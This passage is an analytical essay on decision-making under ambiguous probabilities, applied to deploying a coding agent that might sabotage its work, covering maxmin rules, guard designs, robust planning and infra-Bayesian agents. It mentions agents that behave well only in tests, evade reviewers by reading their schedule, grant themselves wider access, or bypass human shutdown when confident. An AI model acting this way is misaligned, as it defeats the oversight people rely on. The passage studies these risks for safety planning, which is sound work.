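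The smooth ambiguity model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, assigns probabilities to the possible values of an uncertain probability. Suppose the managers are 90% sure that q is 0.1%, and otherwise think it is 1%. Their average q is 0.19%, at which full deployment is slightly better than restriction (61.8 against 56.1). Before averaging, however, the model applies a curve to each expected value v, such as −e^(−v/100), that penalises bad values more than it rewards good ones. With this curve, full deployment is worth the same as a guaranteed 38.7 and restriction the same as a guaranteed 55.9, so the managers restrict. A more sharply bent curve brings the answer closer to maxmin. The model describes caution well, but managers who cannot justify a probability for sabotage may find it just as hard to justify being 90% sure of one.

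### Rules that leave a choice

The philosopher Isaac Levi thought a set of probabilities should sometimes leave the decision open. He called an option E-admissible if it has the highest expected value for at least one probability in the set. Full deployment and restriction are both E-admissible, because full deployment is best at probabilities below 0.22% and restriction is best above that. Delay is never best within the range, so the managers can discard it. Levi allowed a second criterion for choosing between the remaining two, such as comparing their worst cases, which would again lead the managers to choose restriction.

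A more permissive rule, maximality, discards an option only if some other option is better for every probability in the set. The forum post *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* presents this rule as a natural extension of maximising expected value. Maximality and Levi's test give the same result for these three options, but they differ if we add a partial deployment that pays 70 or −10,000. Partial deployment is better than restriction at q = 0.1% and better than full deployment at q = 1%, so neither of them rules it out under maximality. But at every value of q, at least one of them is better than partial deployment. Partial deployment is therefore permissible under maximality but fails Levi's test.

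Comparing options two at a time misses this. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, contrasts maxmin, maximality and E-admissibility, and notes that all three agree with ordinary expected value when the set holds only one probability. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) applies these rules and others, including maximax, to a small numerical example. Maximax chooses the option whose highest expected value is greatest, so the managers would choose full deployment under it.

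In economist Truman Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986), people keep the status quo unless an alternative is better under every probability in their set. If the company has not yet deployed the agent, delay is the status quo. Restriction is better than delay across the whole range, so the managers choose restriction. If the agent already has full access, neither alternative is better at every value of q, because full deployment is best at 0.1%. The managers then leave the agent running with full access, even though the payoffs and evidence are the same as in the first case.

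This makes the choice of status quo important, and that choice is often open to dispute. Suppose the supplier replaces the agent with a new version. The managers could say that the status quo is an agent with full access, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict it. A regulator could say that nobody has yet deployed this version, which puts the burden on the company. Bewley's rule describes how organisations often behave, but it gives no reason to prefer either account of the status quo.

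### How much depends on the range

The managers' answer depends at least as much on the range as on the rule.

| Range for q | Maxmin | Minimax regret | E-admissible options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.2% | Full deployment | Full deployment | Full deployment |
| 0.1% to 1% | Restriction | Restriction | Full deployment, restriction |
| 0.1% to 5% | Delay | Restriction | All three |
| 0% to 100% | Delay | Delay | All three |

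Under maxmin, only the top of the range matters here. The managers deploy fully if the top is below 0.22%, restrict the agent if it is between 0.22% and 2.9%, and delay if it is higher. The range of 0.1% to 1% came from a starting probability of 1%. If they had started from 20%, as they did when considering code review, clean tests would have left a range of 2.4% to 20%, so they would delay.

The managers therefore still have to defend a prior when they use maxmin. A company eager to deploy could report a narrow range and call the result a worst-case analysis, while an opponent could insist on the full range from 0% to 100%, under which no number of clean tests would justify deployment. Anyone who uses maxmin in a safety case needs to explain why the top of the range is where it is, and readers should check how far it would have to move to change the decision. In this example, restriction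 remains preferable to delay under maxmin until the top of the range has almost tripled.

### The case for a single probability

The philosopher Adam Elga argued in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) that a perfectly rational person has a single probability for each event. His argument uses two bets offered one after the other. In a version adapted to the agent, a broker offers to sell the managers a $40 ticket that pays $10,000 if the agent is sabotage-prone. Whatever they answer, the broker then offers them $60 to issue an identical ticket. If they accept both offers, the payouts cancel and they make $20 whether or not the agent is sabotage-prone.

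With q between 0.1% and 1%, each ticket is worth between $10 and $100. The first offer could lose $30 on average, and the second could lose $40. Managers who apply maxmin to each offer separately will refuse both and miss the guaranteed $20 from accepting both. Anyone who assigns q a single value will accept at least one, because the first offer is favourable if q is above 0.4% and the second is favourable if q is below 0.6%.

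If the managers know that both offers are coming, they can treat them as one decision. Maxmin then recommends accepting both, because that guarantees $20, which is better than the worst case of any other plan. Elga objected to replies of this kind. Someone who has refused the first bet faces the second with the same prospects as someone who was never offered the first, so it is hard to see why the earlier refusal should matter. Chandler replies that Elga did not show that only people with single probabilities satisfy Elga's principle, and argues that at least one version of the imprecise model, though not every version, satisfies a slightly weaker principle.

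Followers of Savage, such as the economist Milton Friedman, also argue that choices reveal probabilities. By restricting the agent, the managers act as if q were between 0.22% and 2.9%, and enough such decisions might narrow their implied probability to a single figure. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, replies that one could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, but this does not show that the dogs never face uncertainty. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Jon Elster, a political scientist could be pressed for the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would think of acting on the answer.

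The odds implied by the managers' choices need not be a single figure either. If the managers set separate buying and selling prices, as Walley described, they act as if q were 0.1% when they buy the broker's ticket and 1% when they issue one.

Being undecided is different from being indifferent, though defenders of single probabilities may object that the managers must choose something either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a test that separates the two. If the managers were indifferent between full deployment and restriction, an extra $1,000 for restriction would make them prefer it. If they are undecided because the better option depends on q, the $1,000 will not have that effect, since full deployment is still better at 0.1% and worse at 1%.

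Elga's example is a good reason to consider related decisions together, but it gives the managers no evidence about q. A manager who settles on 0.21% will deploy the agent fully, and one who settles on 0.23% will restrict it, although no test they have run could distinguish these figures. A single figure is less useful to readers of the safety case than knowing that the decision changes at 0.22% and that the evidence allows values on both sides.

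### Sunstein on maxmin in regulation

Sunstein, a legal scholar who once headed the White House office that reviews federal regulations, considers whether governments should use maxmin. He mostly discusses an older version, usually spelled "maximin", which ignores probabilities and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The managers would delay under this version, as they would under maxmin with a range from 0% to 100%.

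His main concern is what the rule makes people give up. Eliminating the worst-case scenarios for AI would also eliminate large gains in money, health and safety. A rule that eliminated every pandemic risk might require people to stay at home indefinitely. Precautions can also create new risks. He imagines a society that faces many potential catastrophes of unknown probability, along with many lesser but still very serious hazards, some of them 90% likely. If it spends heavily to remove even one of the catastrophes, it may have nothing left for the hazards that are almost certain to occur.

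The philosopher John Rawls recommended the maximin rule only when the probabilities are unknown, the alternatives have outcomes one can hardly accept, and the chooser cares little for anything above the guaranteed minimum. Sunstein thinks this defence risks being trivial, because anyone would accept a very small loss to avoid a possible catastrophe. Real disputes arise when a precaution is expensive.

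Sunstein rejects two other common objections. The first, often made by economists, is that the rule requires infinite risk aversion, since its followers would make any sacrifice to avoid a tiny chance of disaster. He replies that the rule is meant for people who don't know whether the chance is tiny. The second is that Knightian uncertainty doesn't exist. He takes more seriously the objection that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare, because regulators can usually say something about the probability, for example that the chance of a catastrophe is between 1% and 5%.

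If regulators know the range, they may not need a worst-case rule. Sunstein suggests breakeven analysis, which means checking whether one option is better throughout the range. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, regulators should adopt it even if they don't know any probabilities within that range. By the same reasoning, the managers should prefer restriction to delay, but they can't use it to choose between restriction and full deployment.

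He accepts maximin when the worst case under one option is much worse than under the other, the possible gains are not hugely different, and following the rule would not cause extremely large losses. If a new technology could either bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million, he would not ban it merely to avoid that loss. He thinks strong protective measures are reasonable, including for AI, when the possible harm is catastrophic, its probability is unknown, and waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

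By these conditions, the managers have a good case for restriction over full deployment, because they give up 40 to avoid an additional loss of 18,000. They have a weaker case for delay over restriction, because they would give up another 60 to avoid a loss of 2,000. The conditions leave "much worse" to judgement, so they help more with clear cases like the first than with the second.

### A guard that weighs rival theories

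The managers make one decision about the agent, but software could also check each of the agent's actions before it takes effect. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes how such a guard might limit the chance of harm when the true theory of the world is unknown. Averaging the estimates of harm from different theories is dangerous if the other theories outweigh the correct one. Using the highest estimate is safe, but if implausible theories are included, the guard will block almost every action. The paper's solution is to use the highest estimate from the theories that are still plausible.

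Suppose the agent proposes a change to a bank's software, and the guard has three theories about the agent.

| Theory | Probability given the evidence | Chance that the change is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is harmless apart from honest mistakes | 90% | 0.01% |
| The agent sometimes sabotages its work | 9% | 2% |
| The agent targets this bank | 1% | 30% |

A guard with a 1% limit would allow the change if it used the average chance of harm, which is about 0.49%, but would refuse it if it used the second or third theory.

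The simplest results assume that observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that the theories are distinct and can be listed, and that the true theory is on the list with a prior probability above zero. Then, as evidence accumulates, the probability of the true theory approaches 100% (Proposition 3.1). The guard looks for the theory with the largest value of

probability of the theory × chance of harm under that theory

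After enough observations, the chance of harm under this cautious theory is at least as high as the true chance (Proposition 3.3), but the proposition does not specify how many observations are enough. In the example, the guard would use the third theory's 30% chance of harm.

An agent's actions affect what the guard observes next, so the observations are rarely independent. Bengio and colleagues therefore prove a second set of results that don't require independence. For any small δ, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the true theory's probability never falls below δ times its prior (Proposition 4.2). Evidence can mislead the guard for a while, but it is unlikely to make the true theory look extremely implausible. Dividing the largest product from the formula above by δ times the true theory's prior therefore gives a weak bound on the chance of harm (Proposition 4.3). If δ is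 5% and that prior is 10%, the bound in the example is 0.3% / 0.5%, or 60%. With a smaller prior, the bound could exceed 100% and be uninformative.

To get the stronger bound, the guard first discards implausible theories. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guard always keeps the true theory (Proposition 4.4), because that theory's probability stays above α and the combined probability cannot exceed 100%. Whenever the guard keeps the true theory, the highest chance of harm among the kept theories is an upper bound on the true chance (Proposition 4.5).

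In the example, the guard allows the change when α is 20%, which keeps only the first theory, and refuses it when α is 5%, which also keeps the second. With δ at 5% and a prior of 10% on the true theory, the guarantee requires an α below 0.5%, which keeps all three theories and gives a bound of 30%. But the guard has no way to identify the true theory, so it can't look up that theory's prior. Somebody has to assume a minimum for that prior, which is the same kind of judgement as choosing the top of the managers' range.

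Bengio and colleagues tested the guards in a simulated game. In each round, an agent chose one of ten actions and received a random reward whose average depended on a hidden string of ten binary digits. A reward above a threshold caused an explosion, which ended the game. Each game lasted at most 25 rounds, and they ran 10,000 games for each setting. With a low α, the guard rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. Explosions were common when α was close to 1. At values in between, the guard performed much like one that averaged the theories, sometimes doing worse on both reward and explosions and sometimes better on both.

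The guarantee applies only where α is very low. There are 1,024 possible strings, so each has a prior of about 0.1%, and a guarantee with δ at 5% needs α below about 1 in 20,000. At high values of α, the guard usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. Even a guard that knew the hidden string did badly when it allowed any action with up to a 10% chance of an explosion, because 25 actions with a 10% chance each would together have a 93% chance of causing one. For the same reason, the coding company would have to set its limit for each task at about 1 in 100 million.

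The guard also depends on someone recording harm correctly. As long as the records are accurate, a theory that predicts harm and a theory that predicts recorded harm fit the evidence equally well. Tests that find no harm likewise cannot distinguish a harmless agent from one that behaves well only in tests, but a guard with a low enough α would keep both theories and use the one that predicts more harm. Bengio and colleagues list other open problems, including how to calculate the probabilities for realistic theories, how to avoid excessive caution, and how to stop the agent from finding loopholes in the guard's estimates.

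### Later designs

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes such a guard as one use for a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. The Scientist AI would estimate the chance that an action causes harm under several interpretations of a safety rule, and reject the action if that chance was too high. It could also refuse to answer questions with an almost impossible premise, since its answers would be unreliable.

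*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea further. Its guard uses a single probability for each question, averaged over theories, instead of searching for the worst plausible theory. The guard withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm too much relative to withholding it. When probabilities are small, changes in log-odds track relative changes in probability, so a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% counts about as much as one from 10% to 18%. The design assumes that withholding is the safe default, so someone must decide what counts as doing nothing, as with Bewley's rule.

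Their main theorem concerns the guard's own trustworthiness. They group possible predictors by how well they score in training, and let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training. If training raises that share by at most a factor of C, then

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If R were 1 in 1 million and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most 0.1%. But neither number can be calculated directly in practice. The researchers expect R to be tiny because serious harm would need many coordinated errors, and they expect C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its predictions. They acknowledge that failing to find dangerous predictors would not prove that R is small, though finding many would refute it. The theorem also doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes. It shows what a developer would have to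 demonstrate, but it doesn't yet provide a probability for a safety case.

An agent can also be cautious without using a set of probabilities. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, contrast their design with maxmin over several priors. Their theoretical agent has one prior, but it believes that rewards could fall as low as −L, although actual rewards always lie between 0 and 1. Once it is used to high rewards, it expects to have little to gain and much to lose from an unfamiliar plan. It hands control to a trusted mentor whenever the best expected reward it can find falls to −1 or below. If L is 999 and the agent otherwise expects a reward of 1, a 0.2% chance of a permanent reward of −L is enough to trigger the handover.

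Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor, and that it will not be the first to cause any event with a sufficiently simple description. These results apply to an idealised agent that no computer could run exactly, and they guarantee the agent's safety only if its mentors are safe. The choice of L also plays much the same role as the top of the managers' range.

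### Does safe AI need incomplete preferences?

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues that an AI system needs to be uncertain about what people want. It studies a game in which a robot tries to do what a human prefers. The robot can act at once, do nothing, or defer to the human, who may then switch it off.

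Suppose the robot is certain that an action is worth 10 to the human, and that the human makes the wrong choice 10% of the time. Acting at once is worth 10 and deferring is worth only 9, so the robot avoids oversight. Now suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, but deferring is worth 5 (0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 1), because the human will usually block a bad action. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if the human makes mistakes, deferring is never the best choice for a robot with no uncertainty. In 1,000 simulations, a robot that used only its best estimate of the human's preferences never deferred.

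One argument for allowing incomplete preferences concerns how developers collect data. People who compare two answers from a language model usually have to pick one, even if one is kinder, the other is more accurate, and they cannot rank them. They may then choose differently on different days, and a robot will treat the inconsistency as error. A robot with no uncertainty would then have a reason to bypass them even if they were perfectly rational. Letting people say that they cannot compare the two answers removes this reason.

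The word "requires" in the paper's title is too strong as a claim about AI in general. The proofs assume that the robot aims for what is best for the human, and the managers don't know whether their agent does. A sabotage-prone agent could be very uncertain about the managers' wishes and have no reason to defer to them. Even in the game, uncertainty is not always enough, since a robot that is fairly confident in its own judgment may bypass a human who often makes mistakes. With incomplete preferences, the proof shows only that no other option is clearly better than deferring. This is similar to maximality, under which an option can be permitted without being required.

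The argument also does not support using a range for q. Benavoli and colleagues argue that an AI system can learn about people's preferences with ordinary single probabilities, even if those preferences are incomplete. They are responding to critics who think AI systems should learn with sets of probabilities.

Lastly, Benavoli and colleagues require that an order to shut down take absolute priority over the robot's task. A large fixed bonus for obeying is not enough, because the reward from completing enough tasks could exceed it. Absolute priority works for shutdown because the order is clear and engineers can plan for what follows. They recognise that it causes problems when outcomes are uncertain. A robot that put "do not kill" above everything else could never drive a car, since every journey carries some chance of a fatal accident.

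## Planning against the worst case over many steps

The managers used the maxmin rule to choose once whether to deploy the agent, restrict it or delay. A company that runs an agent for years makes that choice repeatedly, and a compromise in one period can harm every later period. A worst-case plan therefore has to consider each choice's possible later effects as well as its immediate effects.

### Markov decision processes

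A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of such a problem. It has a set of states, a choice of actions in each state, a reward for each action, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of moving to each possible next state. The process is "Markov" because those probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A plan, usually called a policy, assigns an action to each situation. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. Grand-Clément (2026) points out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that 1 − γ can also be read as the chance that the project ends after any one period.

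Suppose the coding company sets its agent's access at the start of each period. Wide access, which lets the agent change live systems, brings in 10 per period (in thousands of dollars), and narrow access brings in 6. In each period, the agent has some chance q of taking permanent control of the company's systems, which costs 10 in every later period. With a discount factor of 0.99, this compromise is worth −10 / (1 − 0.99), or −1,000.

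If the managers knew q, the value v of always allowing wide access would satisfy

v = 10 + 0.99 × [(1 − q) × v + q × (−1,000)]

The first term is this period's reward, and the bracket is the average value of the next state. An equation like this, which defines a state's value in terms of the values of the states that may follow it, is called a Bellman equation. The solution here is v = (10 − 990q) / (0.01 + 0.99q). For narrow access, the 10 becomes a 6.

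The managers know only a range for each q.

| Access | Reward per period | Chance of compromise per period | Worst-case value | Best-case value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 10 | 0.1% to 2% | −329 | 820 |
| Narrow | 6 | 0.05% to 0.2% | 336 | 525 |

Wide access is by far the better choice if both chances are at the bottom of their ranges, but if both are at the top, it is worse than switching the agent off, which would be worth 0.

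### The robust Bellman equation

A robust MDP replaces each transition probability with a set of permitted ones. Iyengar (2005) and, in the same year, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui worked out how to solve the most common version. The planner picks a policy, and an imaginary opponent, which researchers call nature, then picks the permitted probabilities that are worst for that policy. The planner wants the policy with the highest worst-case value, which satisfies

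v(s) = max over actions a of { min over permitted P of [ r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′) × v(s′) ] }

Here r(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, and the sum averages the values of the possible next states s′, weighted by the probabilities P. The "min" is the only difference from an ordinary Bellman equation.

The unknown value appears on both sides of the equation, so we use value iteration to find it. The planner guesses a value, computes the right-hand side, and uses the result as the next guess. The calculation for the company goes as follows.

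1. Start by guessing that the working state is worth 0.
2. For each kind of access, find the worst permitted q. A compromise is worth −1,000, which is worse than carrying on, so nature picks the top of each range, 2% and 0.2%.
3. Work out what each kind of access is then worth. Wide access gives 10 − 0.99 × 20 = −9.8, and narrow access gives 6 − 0.99 × 2 = 4.02.
4. Keep the larger figure, 4.02, as the new guess and go back to step 2. The next round gives −5.9 and 7.99.

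Each round shrinks the remaining error by at least 1%, because γ is 0.99. The estimate reaches 235 after 100 rounds and 335 after 500, close to its final value of 336. In a model with more states, step 2 moves as much probability as the permitted set allows towards the next states with the lowest values. Those values change from round to round, so the worst-case probabilities can change as well.

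The robust plan is narrow access in every period. Even one period of wide access followed by narrow access forever has a worst-case value of only 316. Wide access would become the robust choice if the top of its range fell from 2% to about 0.5%.

The plan with the highest worst-case value can still be dangerous. If the chance of a compromise is 0.2% per period, the chance of at least one within 100 periods is 18%. The plan still has the highest value under the equation because its rewards outweigh that risk, so managers who also want a fixed limit on the chance of harm have to impose it separately.

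### Letting nature choose separately

The robust Bellman equation uses the worst permitted probabilities for each state and action independently. A set of permitted probabilities that allows this is called rectangular. For example, if one probability can be anything from 0.1% to 2%, and another can be anything from 0.05% to 0.2% regardless of the first, the permitted pairs fill a rectangle. If a high value of one ruled out a high value of the other, the rectangle would be missing a corner, and the set would not be rectangular.

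*The Geometry of Robust Value Functions* (2022) credits this condition to Iyengar and to Nilim and El Ghaoui. A looser version lets nature choose separately in each state, but allows its choices for different actions in the same state to be linked. When nature chooses separately for every action, there is always a best plan that picks a definite action in each state. Under the looser version, the best plan may have to pick actions at random, as the company did when it decided which code changes to review.

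Rectangularity makes the problem solvable because nature's worst choice overall is then its worst choice in each place, and value iteration can find these one at a time. Without it, even working out the worst-case value of a single given plan can be NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problem grows. Grand-Clément proves this with a network in which only one point gives a reward, so nature's worst choice is the one that makes the process return there as rarely as possible. For each point, the chances of arriving there must add up to 1 across all the points the process could come from, so nature's choices at different points depend on one another. Finding nature's worst choice then shows whether some route visits every point exactly once before returning, a problem already known to be NP-hard.

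*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) attributes the difficulty to the loss of a Bellman update that converges on the right answer. Grand-Clément also proves a converse for permitted sets that are closed and convex, where convex means that the set contains every average of its members. The robust Bellman equation gives the right value for all rewards, discount factors and starting points only if such a set is rectangular in at least the looser sense.

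A rectangular set makes planning too pessimistic when danger in one state rules out danger in another. Suppose the company has ten codebases and assigns the agent to one of them at random each period. The managers are sure that the agent would target only one, but don't know which. With wide access, the chance of compromise is 2% on the target and 0.1% on each of the other nine, an average of 0.29%. Wide access is then worth 554 whichever codebase is the target, which is more than narrow access is worth even in its best case. But a rectangular set can't include the constraint that only one codebase is a target. Its worst case is a 2% chance on all ten, so the value of wide access falls back to −329 and the managers choose narrow access.

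A shared cause does not always have this effect. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) discusses uncertainty sets in which a few common factors drive all the transitions and nature picks each factor separately. A plan's worst-case value is then the same as if nature had chosen separately for every state and action, because the choice that is worst for the planner in one state is also worst in the others. The managers therefore need to ask whether the worst cases in their model could all be true together.

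### Keeping to a plan

Economists arrived at rectangularity by asking when someone who follows the maxmin rule will carry out a plan they made earlier. A simplified version of one of Grand-Clément's examples shows how such a person can fail to carry out the plan.

A coin toss will decide which of two jobs the company gets. The payoffs depend on a probability p, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The first job pays 1 − p on average. On the second, the company can either decline and get 0, or take a gamble worth 2p − 1 on average. Before the toss, the best plan is to gamble half the time if the second job comes up. Its average payoff is

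½ × (1 − p) + ½ × ½ × (2p − 1) = ¼

whatever p is, because a high p hurts the first job and helps the second. A plan of never gambling guarantees only 0, since p might be 1.

When the second job comes up, gambling half the time is worth (2p − 1) / 2, which could be as low as −½. Managers who apply maxmin again at this point will decline, abandoning their plan even though they have learned nothing about p.

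Epstein and Schneider (2003) proved that people who follow maxmin are dynamically consistent, meaning that new information never makes them want to abandon their plan, if and only if their sets of probabilities are rectangular and they update each member by Bayes' rule. The value of a plan then obeys a nested formula, which *Equivalence Between Time Consistency and Nested Formula* (2017) sets out:

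value now = min over next-step probabilities of the average of [ payoff now + discount factor × value next period ]

This is the inner step of the robust Bellman equation. The same condition lets a computer solve the problem, and a person carry out the plan, one period at a time without the person later wanting to change it.

Any set of probabilities can be enlarged until it is rectangular, and *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players* (2014) describes Epstein and Schneider's construction of the smallest rectangular set that contains the original. In the example, the enlarged set lets p be 1 for the first job and 0 for the second. The managers then plan from the start to decline the second job and stick to that plan, so they become consistent by giving up a hedge worth ¼. The same paper constructs a game with several players in which rectangular beliefs do not ensure consistency.

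The seriousness of the original reversal depends partly on how we define consistency over time. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014) shows that some decision problems satisfy a weaker standard than Epstein and Schneider's without satisfying theirs. In practice, managers who are confident that the same p applies to both jobs can also commit to a plan before the toss and not reconsider it.

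### What data can change

Planners usually build the permitted set by letting each transition probability differ from its observed frequency by some margin, which they reduce as observations accumulate. By the rule of three, 150 clean periods of wide access would support the company's upper limit of 2%, and 1,500 clean periods of narrow access would support 0.2%. After 600 clean periods of wide access, the limit for wide access would fall to 0.5%, and its worst-case value would rise from −329 to 338, just above that of narrow access.

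Grand-Clément notes that the chance that a plan does at least as well as its calculated worst case is no lower than the chance that the permitted set contains the true probabilities. The company has 95% confidence in each of its two limits, so it can be at least 90% confident that both are correct, and therefore that the plan will do at least as well as its calculated worst case.

The company can learn how risky wide access is only by allowing it. If the true chance of compromise is 2% per period, the agent will compromise the company after 50 periods on average, and almost certainly within 600. If the company keeps to narrow access, the range for wide access never shrinks and the plan never changes. Testing wide access on copies of the company's systems would avoid the danger, but the managers would again have to ask whether the agent behaves the same way in tests as it does on the real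 systems.

The worst-case value covers an agent that changes its behaviour over time, provided its probability of causing a compromise stays within the range in every period. If the plan is fixed and the set is rectangular, the agent can't make the worst case any worse by holding back in early periods. But if an agent behaves perfectly for 600 periods and then attacks with certainty, its probability of causing a compromise falls outside the range, and its clean record will have helped to narrow that range.

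A robust plan of this kind also ignores what happens along the way. Grand-Clément proves that when the permitted set is rectangular, closed and convex, a policy that ignores the past does as well as any policy that uses it. But ignoring the past can waste information about facts that are fixed but unknown. In one of the examples, a planner chooses between two actions in every second period. One action always leads to a reward of 1 and the other never does, but the planner doesn't know which is which. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best policy without memory is to choose at random, which is worth 24.9. A policy that chooses at random once and remembers the result is worth 49.3. If the permitted set also includes every average of the two possibilities, each action can work half the time, and memory becomes useless. An agent's aims are probably closer to a fixed fact than to a new coin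 toss each period.

More data cannot correct for a state or action that is missing from the model. The permitted set covers only moves between listed states, so, like the managers' list of ways to commit sabotage, it omits routes to harm that nobody has thought of. Suppose an agent with narrow access can grant itself wider access, which adds a 1% chance of compromise per period. Including this route lowers the worst-case value of narrow access from 336 to −269. Switching the agent off would then be the best choice, but the company's model also omits that action.

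### Hypotheses that leave gaps

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, is an attempt to combine worst-case planning with learning. The main guarantees for an ordinary Bayesian learner, like those for the guard that weighed rival theories, assume that one of the learner's hypotheses describes its environment completely and correctly. That assumption is implausible for an agent in the real world, because the world contains the agent itself and other things at least as complicated.

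An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can leave some features of the world unquantified. The hypothesis is true if the world's behaviour always stays within the set. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe fairly well how objects move when the robot pushes them, but only a set of probabilities can describe what people will do, partly because people may react to the robot's past behaviour.

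A learner can combine hypotheses in two ways. In a classical mixture, it gives each hypothesis a weight and averages over them, as a Bayesian would. In a Knightian mixture, it assigns no weights and judges each policy by the hypothesis under which that policy does worst. The coding company could use a classical mixture for how often its reviewers miss a mistake, which it can measure, and a Knightian mixture for whether its agent is prone to sabotage.

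The learner also updates in an unusual way. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), who built agents of this kind for *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe each member of the set as a probability distribution μ with a scale λ and an offset b. It values a policy at

λ × (average reward under μ) + b

When an observation rules out some possible futures, the reward the policy would have earned in them is added to the offset b instead of being dropped. In the two-job example, learning that the second job has come up adds the first job's contribution, ½ × (1 − p), to b. Gambling half the time is then still worth ¼ for every p, so the managers keep to their plan.

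This keeps plans consistent over time without a rectangular set, so the managers can keep the hedge. But they must count the value of a job they now know they did not get, and someone who cares only about the job they have may see no reason to do that.

A hypothesis can also describe an environment that responds to the policy itself, by assigning a different set of outcomes to each policy. The coding agent that read the review schedule was an example, since its success depended on how the reviewers chose what to check. Human drivers also learn what to expect from a self-driving car and adjust to it. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, usually assumes that the environment responds only to what the agent actually does.

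### Experiments against ordinary learners

Aryal and colleagues compared their infra-Bayesian agent with Bayesian ones on very simple problems. Most were two-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two options, or arms, with uncertain payoffs. To check the program, they first gave an infra-Bayesian agent only one distribution, so it had no others to consider when planning for the worst case. It behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in all four environments they tried.

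Aryal and colleagues then used two arms whose chances of paying out could change at every step. The first arm's chance lay between 30% and 70%, and the second's between 40% and 80%. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average payout of at least 0.4 per step. Compared with always making the better choice, it can lose at most 0.3 per step, while an agent that always chose the first arm could lose 0.5. Each Bayesian agent started out certain of one particular pair of chances, and some of those pairs favour the first arm. They acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm, so the result shows mainly that a Bayesian agent's choice depends on its prior, which the ranges do not determine. The infra-Bayesian agent also learned nothing in this test and would have kept choosing the second arm however often the first one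 paid out.

Aryal and colleagues used Newcomb's problem to test the agent in an environment that responds to its policy. A closed box contains $10 if a predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. An open box always contains $1, and the agent can take the closed box alone or both. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking one box is worth 10α on average, and taking both is worth 1 + 10 × (1 − α). Taking one box is better when α is above 55%, and the agent switched to one box at that point. It knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so the test involved no ambiguity or learning. The agent succeeded because it compared policies instead of separate actions. Aryal and colleagues note that an agent following evidential decision theory, which treats a choice as evidence about the prediction, would also take one box, though in their view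 for the wrong reason.

In the most informative experiment, one arm gave a reward of 1 with a 70% chance and the other with a 30% chance, and the agent had to learn which was which. In a "risky" world, the 70% arm could also cause a catastrophic loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned probabilities to which arm was the 70% arm, but not to whether the world was risky. The reported losses imply that each run lasted 100 pulls and that, in a risky world, each pull of the 70% arm had a 1% chance of catastrophe. Regret in the table is the expected shortfall compared with the best policy for an agent that knew the true world.

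| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent matched a Bayesian agent that had the right prior and did far better than one whose prior was badly wrong. Thompson sampling, in which a Bayesian agent explores by acting on a hypothesis drawn at random from its beliefs, barely helped the overconfident agent. That agent still had a catastrophe in 64.5% of runs. In mostly safe worlds, however, the infra-Bayesian agent was so cautious that it took the worse arm on almost every pull, which made its median regret about a hundred times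 higher.

Aryal and colleagues tried only two priors in this experiment, 1% and 99%, and a less extreme one might have removed most of the difference between the agents. One arm gives an average reward of 0.7 per pull in a safe world and −9.3 in a risky one, while the other gives 0.3. A Bayesian agent that knows which arm is which will therefore avoid the first if it thinks the world is more than 4% likely to be risky. The infra-Bayesian agent's advantage is over Bayesian agents whose priors are below 4%. This advantage still helps a company that cannot tell whether its own prior should be 1% or 20%, because the company doesn't have to choose.

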